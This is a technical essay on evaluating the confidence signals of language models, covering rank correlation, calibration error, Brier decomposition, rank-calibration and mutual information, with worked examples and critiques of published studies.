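Asking more questions doesn't always prevent false positives. Murayama and colleagues also simulated a comparison between two conditions that used different items, such as emotional and neutral words. The t test again gave too many false positives, this time even with longer lists. Comparing models' average ρ on two question sets, such as law and medicine, carries the same risk.

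### Averaging over datasets

Liu and Cohan asked whether models use phrases such as "I think" and "it is likely" consistently across tasks. They tested 13 models on 11 datasets. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they sampled 20 more answers to the same question and checked how many contradicted the sentence. Within each dataset, they averaged this confidence over all the sentences containing a given phrase and ranked the phrases by their averages. For each model, they computed Spearman's ρ between the rankings for every pair of datasets and averaged these correlations.

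Kumar and colleagues averaged correlations using Fisher's transformation, converting each ρ to z, taking the mean and converting it back. They call the ordinary mean statistically unsound, which is too strong, because the two methods give noticeably different results only when the coefficients differ widely. For GPT-4's five correlations in their table, the ordinary mean is 0.414 and Fisher's is 0.415. For coefficients of 0.20 and 0.90, the means are 0.55 and 0.68.

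Fisher's mean is also risky for coefficients based on few items, because z has no upper limit. If nine correlations are 0.30 and one is 0.999, the ordinary mean is 0.37 and Fisher's is 0.58. A single ρ of exactly 1 has an infinite z, which makes Fisher's mean 1 even if all the other coefficients are 0.30. A perfect correlation can easily occur when two datasets share only three or four phrases, so a paper that uses Fisher's mean should report the number of items behind each coefficient and how it handled perfect correlations.

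A single item can also dominate the correlation when the list is short. If two rankings of four phrases have a ρ of zero, adding a fifth phrase that ranks highest in both raises ρ to 0.5. Liu and Cohan included the absence of a hedging phrase as an item in their list. Removing that item lowered the average correlation from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Most of the apparent consistency in these models came from the difference between hedging and not hedging.

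An average also needs a measure of uncertainty, which depends on what the average represents. GPT-4's five values have a standard deviation of 0.043. Treating the five question sets as a random sample of similar sets gives a 95% interval of about 0.36 to 0.47 for the average, and a range of 0.28 to 0.54 for ρ on one new set. Adding more questions to the existing sets would hardly narrow that range. Liu and Cohan's 11 datasets make 55 pairs, but each dataset appears in ten of them, so the 55 correlations are far from independent.

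### Correlations across a handful of models

Papers often compare models by correlating two summary numbers for each model, such as accuracy and average confidence. The sample size is then the number of models, even if each summary number is computed from thousands of questions.

Liu and Cohan correlated their models' average accuracy with four of their measures of how consistently the models used phrases. They report four Pearson and four Spearman coefficients, all with p < 0.05. But with 13 models, a coefficient has to reach about 0.55 (Pearson) or 0.56 (Spearman) in absolute value to be significant at that level. Only two of the eight do. They are a Pearson r of −0.61 and a Spearman ρ of −0.58, both for the measure of how widely the phrases differ in confidence. The weakest coefficient, a ρ of 0.25, has a p-value of about 0.4 and a 95% interval from −0.36 to 0.71.

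Even 13 overstates the number of independent data points. Five of the models are Qwen3 models of different sizes, three are versions of GPT-5, three are Gemini models and two are Llama models. Models in a family share much of their training, so a pattern across all 13 may only reflect differences among four developers. As the count of orderings showed, four independent points can't give a significant rank correlation.

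## Rank correlation beside calibration metrics

Spearman's ρ depends only on the order of the confidence values, so it can't detect when they are all too high. Calibration metrics can, but a signal can get a perfect calibration score without separating right answers from wrong ones at all.

### Three signals for the same 100 answers

The formula for expected calibration error (ECE) is

ECE = Σ (n_k/n) × |c_k − a_k|

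The sum runs over groups of answers with similar confidence, usually called bins. Bin k holds n_k of the n answers, with an average confidence of c_k and a share a_k of right answers. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each answer's confidence c and its grade z, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ(c − z)²

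Lower is better for both.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Confidence signal A is 0.70 for every answer. Signal B is 0.99 on 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 0.95 on the other 50, of which 25 are right. Relabeled B replaces signal B's 0.99 with 0.90 and its 0.95 with 0.50.

| | Signal A | Signal B | Relabeled B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.275 | 0.17 |
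| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Spearman's ρ | undefined | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Signal B is 0.09 too high on the first 50 answers and 0.45 too high on the rest, for an average gap of 0.27. Relabeling closes both gaps but keeps the order, so AUROC and ρ stay the same, which shows that ρ does not measure overconfidence.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and we can split it into three parts:

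Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability, Σ(n_k/n)(c_k − a_k)², is a calibration error, so lower is better despite the name.
- Resolution, Σ(n_k/n)(a_k − ā)², measures how far accuracy in the groups differs from the overall accuracy ā.
- Uncertainty, ā(1 − ā), depends only on how many answers are right.

The split is exact when all answers in a group have the same confidence. Uncertainty is 0.21 for all three signals. Signal A has zero reliability error and zero resolution, so its score is 0.21. Signal B has a reliability error of 0.105 and a resolution of 0.04, so its score is 0.21 + 0.105 − 0.04 = 0.275. Relabeling removes signal B's reliability error without changing its resolution.

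Resolution is the part related to ρ. For signal B, resolution divided by uncertainty is 0.04/0.21, or 0.19, which matches ρ² (0.44²). This ratio always equals ρ² when the signal has two values and the grades are right or wrong. If the signal has more values, ρ² can be lower than the ratio but never higher, because the ratio is the largest squared correlation with the grades that could be produced by assigning numbers to the signal's values.

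Signal A is useless, yet it beats the original signal B on both ECE and the Brier score. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites signals like A as a reason to report AUROC along with ECE.

Good discrimination can outweigh poor calibration in the Brier score, though it doesn't for signal B. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* gives an example with two invented models. One is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence. The other is right 80% of the time, and states 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, so its confidence identifies every error. The second model has the worse ECE (0.16 against 0) but the better Brier score (0.074 against 0.09). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) groups the Brier score with ECE as a test of whether confidence matches accuracy, but calibration is only one part of the Brier score.

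Gaps in opposite directions can cancel within a bin, as the five answers at the start showed. This can happen even with the common choice of ten equal-width bins, since 0.91 and 0.99 fall into the same bin.

Chance raises ECE, because ECE averages absolute gaps, which can't be negative. If 200 answers are split evenly across ten bins and the true accuracy is near 70% in each, a perfectly calibrated signal has an expected ECE of about 0.08. A paper that reports ECE should therefore give the number of answers and the bins. For token probabilities, it should also give the prompt, since Kim and Kang found that the prompt can change comparisons by both ECE and AUROC.

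### What recalibration can repair

We needed only the share of correct answers at each value of signal B to relabel it. A team that has checked a sample of past answers can do the same for a real model. Histogram binning replaces every score in a bin with the accuracy observed in that bin. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from scores to accuracy, and isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down.

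None of these methods can help signal A, because all 100 answers would still get the same number, whatever replaces 0.70. Recalibration can change or merge the values of a signal, but it can't give different values to two answers with the same score, because it uses only the score. Separating those answers takes new information, such as a second signal or further training of the model.

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested the two kinds of improvement separately. They sampled ten answers to each question from GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and calculated the share that agreed with the most common answer. They trained one version of the model to state this share as its confidence, and another to state the accuracy observed at that share. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions,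 for instance, the second version might be trained to state a confidence of 0.35 when eight of the ten answers agreed.

This replacement lowered ECE by 0.27 on average but left AUROC about the same. The training itself did raise AUROC, from 0.53 to 0.76 on grade-school math problems, presumably because the ten samples contained information that the model's original stated confidence did not.

Better calibration on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on three question sets and tested it on three others. On TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73, but ECE worsened from 0.10 to 0.18. Both metrics improved on the medical and legal questions.

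A team should therefore recalibrate on answers from its own task and measure the result on different answers, because histogram binning gives an ECE of zero by construction on the answers used for the fit. The sample also has to be large enough, since with 50 checked answers in a bin, the observed accuracy has a standard error of about 4 percentage points if the true accuracy is 90%, and about 7 if it is 50%.

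### Rank-calibration

ECE requires confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, but some signals, such as semantic entropy, can exceed 100. The rank-based error that Huang and colleagues propose requires only that the signal's values can be put in order.

Let q(c) be the average quality of answers with confidence c, which is simply their accuracy if the grades are right or wrong. A signal is rank-calibrated if, for every value c,

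P(C′ ≥ c) = P(q(C′) ≥ q(c))

where C′ is the confidence of another answer drawn at random. An answer in the top 10% by confidence must then also be in the top 10% by expected quality. The rank-calibration error (RCE) is the average difference between the two probabilities:

RCE = average of |P(q(C′) ≥ q(c)) − P(C′ ≥ c)| over all answers

Signal B has an RCE of zero. For its higher value, both probabilities are 0.5, and for its lower value both are 1.

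Huang and colleagues prove a theorem that links this to ordinary calibration when grades are right or wrong. If a signal has an RCE of zero, exactly one strictly increasing relabeling makes it perfectly calibrated. That relabeling is q itself, which replaces each value with its accuracy. Conversely, any strictly increasing relabeling of a calibrated signal has an RCE of zero. (They state the theorem for uncertainty, where the relabeling is decreasing.)

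A signal's RCE and ECE can take any pair of values above 0 and up to 0.5. The proof uses signals unrelated to correctness. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time regardless of its confidence, which is 0.60 on half of the answers and 0.40 on the other half. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.40, so the ECE is 0.30. All answers have the same expected accuracy, so the first probability in the RCE is always 1. The second is 0.5 for the answers at 0.60 and 1 for the rest, so the RCE is 0.25.

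We can change either error without changing the other. If the accuracy drops to 70% at both values, the ECE falls to 0.20 and the RCE stays at 0.25. The RCE of an unrelated signal is (1 − Σf²)/2, where f is the share of answers at each value. Using more values therefore raises the RCE, up to 0.5 for a signal without ties, but doesn't change the ECE as long as the confidence values still average 0.50 and none is above the accuracy.

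The RCE can therefore be large even when the ECE is tiny, and only an ECE of exactly zero guarantees an RCE of zero. For example, if confidence is spread evenly from 0.49 to 0.51 and accuracy is always 51%, the ECE is only 0.01 but the RCE is 0.5, the value for a completely uninformative signal.

Unlike ρ, RCE tests only whether accuracy rises with confidence, not by how much. Here are four invented signals, each with groups of equal size.

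| Accuracy, from least to most confident group | AUROC | ρ | RCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 90% (signal B) | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 69%, 71% | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 11%, 10%, 90%, 89% | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 80%, 80% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

The second signal is barely informative but has a perfect RCE. The third separates right from wrong answers very well, but two pairs of neighboring groups are slightly out of order, so its RCE is no better than that of the useless fourth signal. RCE is therefore a poor way to choose between signals unless AUROC or ρ accompanies it.

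Ties cause another problem. A constant signal has an RCE of zero by definition. To estimate RCE from data, Huang and colleagues sort the answers into bins of equal size and compare each bin's rank by confidence with its rank by average quality. If every answer has the same confidence, the bins differ in quality only by chance, so the estimate is near 0.5 instead of zero.

This may explain one of their results. On Natural Questions, with answers graded by their overlap with a reference answer, GPT-3.5's stated confidence had an RCE of 0.487, while the probability of the answer had an RCE of 0.034. We would expect a value so close to 0.5 if the model stated nearly the same confidence every time.

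Huang and colleagues recommend histogram binning for signals with a high RCE. On SQuAD, a set of reading questions, it lowered the RCE of semantic entropy from 0.100 to 0.037. Platt scaling can't lower the RCE as long as its curve rises, because it keeps the order. Huang and colleagues write that the same is true of isotonic regression, but isotonic regression merges neighboring groups that are out of order, which can lower the RCE. For the third signal in the table, it would merge the first two groups and the last two, bringing the RCE to zero.

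### Informative signals with a ρ of zero

Imagine a model that is surest of itself when it repeats a popular misconception.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25 | 10 |
| 90% | 50 | 45 |
| 60% | 25 | 10 |

ρ is exactly zero and AUROC is 0.5, because the errors at the top cancel those at the bottom. But histogram binning would change 90% to 0.90 and both other values to 0.40, which raises AUROC to 0.77 and ρ to 0.52.

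Recalibration can improve AUROC and ρ here because it changes the order of the values. Plotting accuracy against confidence would reveal the pattern, and can prevent a useful signal from being dismissed because its ρ is near zero. A pattern found this way should be confirmed on new answers, since with enough bins some bend will appear by chance.

### Measuring information directly

Mutual information doesn't depend on order at all. It measures how much knowing the confidence reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right. For a group of answers with accuracy p, that uncertainty is the entropy

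h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 bit when half the answers are right, and 0 when all or none are. The mutual information is the entropy for all answers together minus the average entropy within groups of equal confidence:

I = h(ā) − Σ(n_k/n) h(a_k)

The 100 answers have an entropy of h(0.70) = 0.881 bits. Signal B splits them into two groups with entropies of 0.469 and 1, which average 0.735, so the mutual information is 0.147 bits. Signal B therefore removes 0.17 of the initial uncertainty (0.147/0.881). Signal A removes none. The misconception signal has a ρ of zero but removes 0.23, more than signal B.

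*Metacognitive Information Theory* (Dayan, 2023) proposed this measure for people and called it meta-I. In one example, a person judged which way a pattern was tilted in 998 trials and got 855 right. At high confidence, 415 of 420 judgments were right, and at low confidence 440 of 578 were. The entropy of whether a judgment was right was 0.593 bits, and knowing the confidence level reduced it by 0.094 bits, or about 16%.

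*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* uses the normalized version for open-ended questions. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* points out that meta-I doesn't need confidence levels to have an order. But meta-I can't detect miscalibration, because relabeling a signal's values leaves the measure unchanged.

Its main practical weakness is that, in a limited sample, even an unrelated signal appears to carry information. With eight bins and 100 answers, an unrelated signal scores about 0.05 bits on average, a third of signal B's true value. To correct for this, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* shuffles confidence against correctness 2,000 times and subtracts the average shuffled result. With thousands of answers per model, the correction is small.

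In the study, four open models answered 5,000 trivia questions, and confidence was the average log-probability of each answer's tokens. The table shows the three models for which the study reports the accuracy of the most confident half of the answers.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Share of uncertainty removed | Accuracy on the most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (base) | 47.8% | 0.847 | 0.300 | 74.0% |
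| Llama 3 8B (instruction-tuned) | 58.4% | 0.833 | 0.263 | 82.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 62.7% | 0.760 | 0.151 | 80.1% |

The fourth model, Mistral 7B, had an AUROC of 0.792 and a share of 0.206. Mutual information and AUROC ranked the four models in the same order, both here and on Natural Questions. Steyvers and colleagues found the same general pattern with both measures before and after training. In these studies, AUROC alone would have supported the same conclusions. Mutual information is most useful when accuracy might not rise with confidence.

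### Are some metrics better than others?

A survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), *Metacognition in LLMs*, sorts confidence metrics into three tiers:

- ECE and the Brier score are in the lowest tier because they mix up discrimination with the general level of confidence and depend on how researchers group the scores.
- AUROC and phi are in the middle tier because they capture the order of the answers but also depend on how well the model does the task.
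- Meta-d′ and the M-ratio are in the top tier because they correct for task performance.

The objections to the first tier are only partly right. ECE doesn't measure discrimination, so it can't mix it with calibration. The total Brier score does mix the two, but its components don't. Resolution divided by uncertainty is 0.19 for signal B and 0.27 for the misconception signal, close to the 0.17 and 0.23 from mutual information. Grouping is also a problem for mutual information, which rises when researchers divide an informative score into finer groups. Dayan considers this an advantage because it rewards finer judgments.

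The objection to the second tier is correct, because ρ and AUROC both change with accuracy or difficulty. But it also partly applies to the proposed replacements. The ideal observers described earlier judge their own answers perfectly at every d′, yet the share of uncertainty that their confidence removes rises from about 0.06 to 0.19 to 0.32 as d′ goes from 1 to 2 to 3.

Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2025) prove in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* that accuracy sets a lower and an upper limit on how much information predictions can carry. Steyvers and colleagues therefore warn against treating their normalized measure as independent of accuracy. Correcting for the limits would require more information than a single answer and its confidence score provide.

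The evidence for the top tier has also changed. Liu and colleagues take the tiers from an earlier version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, which reported that AUROC and the M-ratio ranked the models in opposite orders. The study has since dropped the M-ratio. For open-ended questions, the earlier version calculated d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forces the M-ratio (meta-d′/d′) close to 1. The July 2026 version puts mutual information in the top tier instead, and mutual information ranks the models in the same order as AUROC.

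Liu and colleagues also argue that when a system may decline to answer, a less accurate model that judges its answers efficiently would outperform a more accurate one that judges them less efficiently. That depends on how large each difference is. When the base Llama model answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, its accuracy rose by 26 percentage points, against 17 for Gemma. But Gemma was still right more often on the questions it kept, by 80.1% to 74.0%. A company choosing between these two models for that purpose should pick Gemma, although its confidence is less informative. (The study reports a perfect rank correlation between mutual information and the gain in accuracy, but with four models even that isn't statistically significant.)

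### Choosing a metric for a decision

Tiers are a poor guide because the best metric depends on how the confidence will be used. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and no answer scores 0. Answering breaks even when the chance of being right is 80%, so a system that treats confidence as a probability should answer when its confidence is at least 0.80. With signal A, it never answers and scores 0. With signal B, it answers everything and scores 70 − 4 × 30 = −50. With relabeled B, it answers only the better half and scores 45 − 4 × 5 = 25.

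At this threshold, signal B is worse than a useless signal because it is overconfident. But a team that had checked past answers could raise the threshold to 0.97 and score the same 25 points without relabeling anything. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration, but discrimination matters more when the threshold is tuned.

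If the costs are unknown, the Brier score is a reasonable summary because it equals an average of such losses over all thresholds from 0 to 1. If the costs are known, the loss at the threshold the system will use is a better measure. One simple warning sign in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) is the share of wrong answers that have confidence above a high level, such as 80%. This share is 100% for signal B and 17% for relabeled B.

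For filtering, one ranking metric is often enough. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that the prediction rejection ratio, another popular metric, was almost perfectly correlated with AUROC. The choice of which answers to compare matters more. Pooling the claims from many long responses can give a high AUROC just because some prompts are easier than others. A user who wants to know which claims in one response to check needs an AUROC calculated within responses.

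Models are hardest to compare when their accuracy differs, because no single metric removes the effect of accuracy in every task. The most direct comparison is to have each model answer the same share of the questions and count how many answers are right. An accuracy–rejection curve shows this for every share, provided that straight lines drawn between tied scores don't inflate it.

| Decision | Main metric | Report with it |
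|---|---|---|
| Rank answers or filter out doubtful ones | AUROC for right-or-wrong grades, ρ for quality scores | Accuracy, the share of answers at each confidence value, and a plot of accuracy or quality against confidence |
| Abstain below a threshold | Share of questions answered and accuracy on them, at that threshold | The cost of an error, and results on answers that played no part in setting the threshold |
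| Read a score as a probability | ECE | Number of answers, the bins, and the parts of the Brier score |
| Compare models of different accuracy | Accuracy when each model answers the same share of questions | Overall accuracy, AUROC, and the M-ratio for two-choice tasks or normalized mutual information for open-ended ones |
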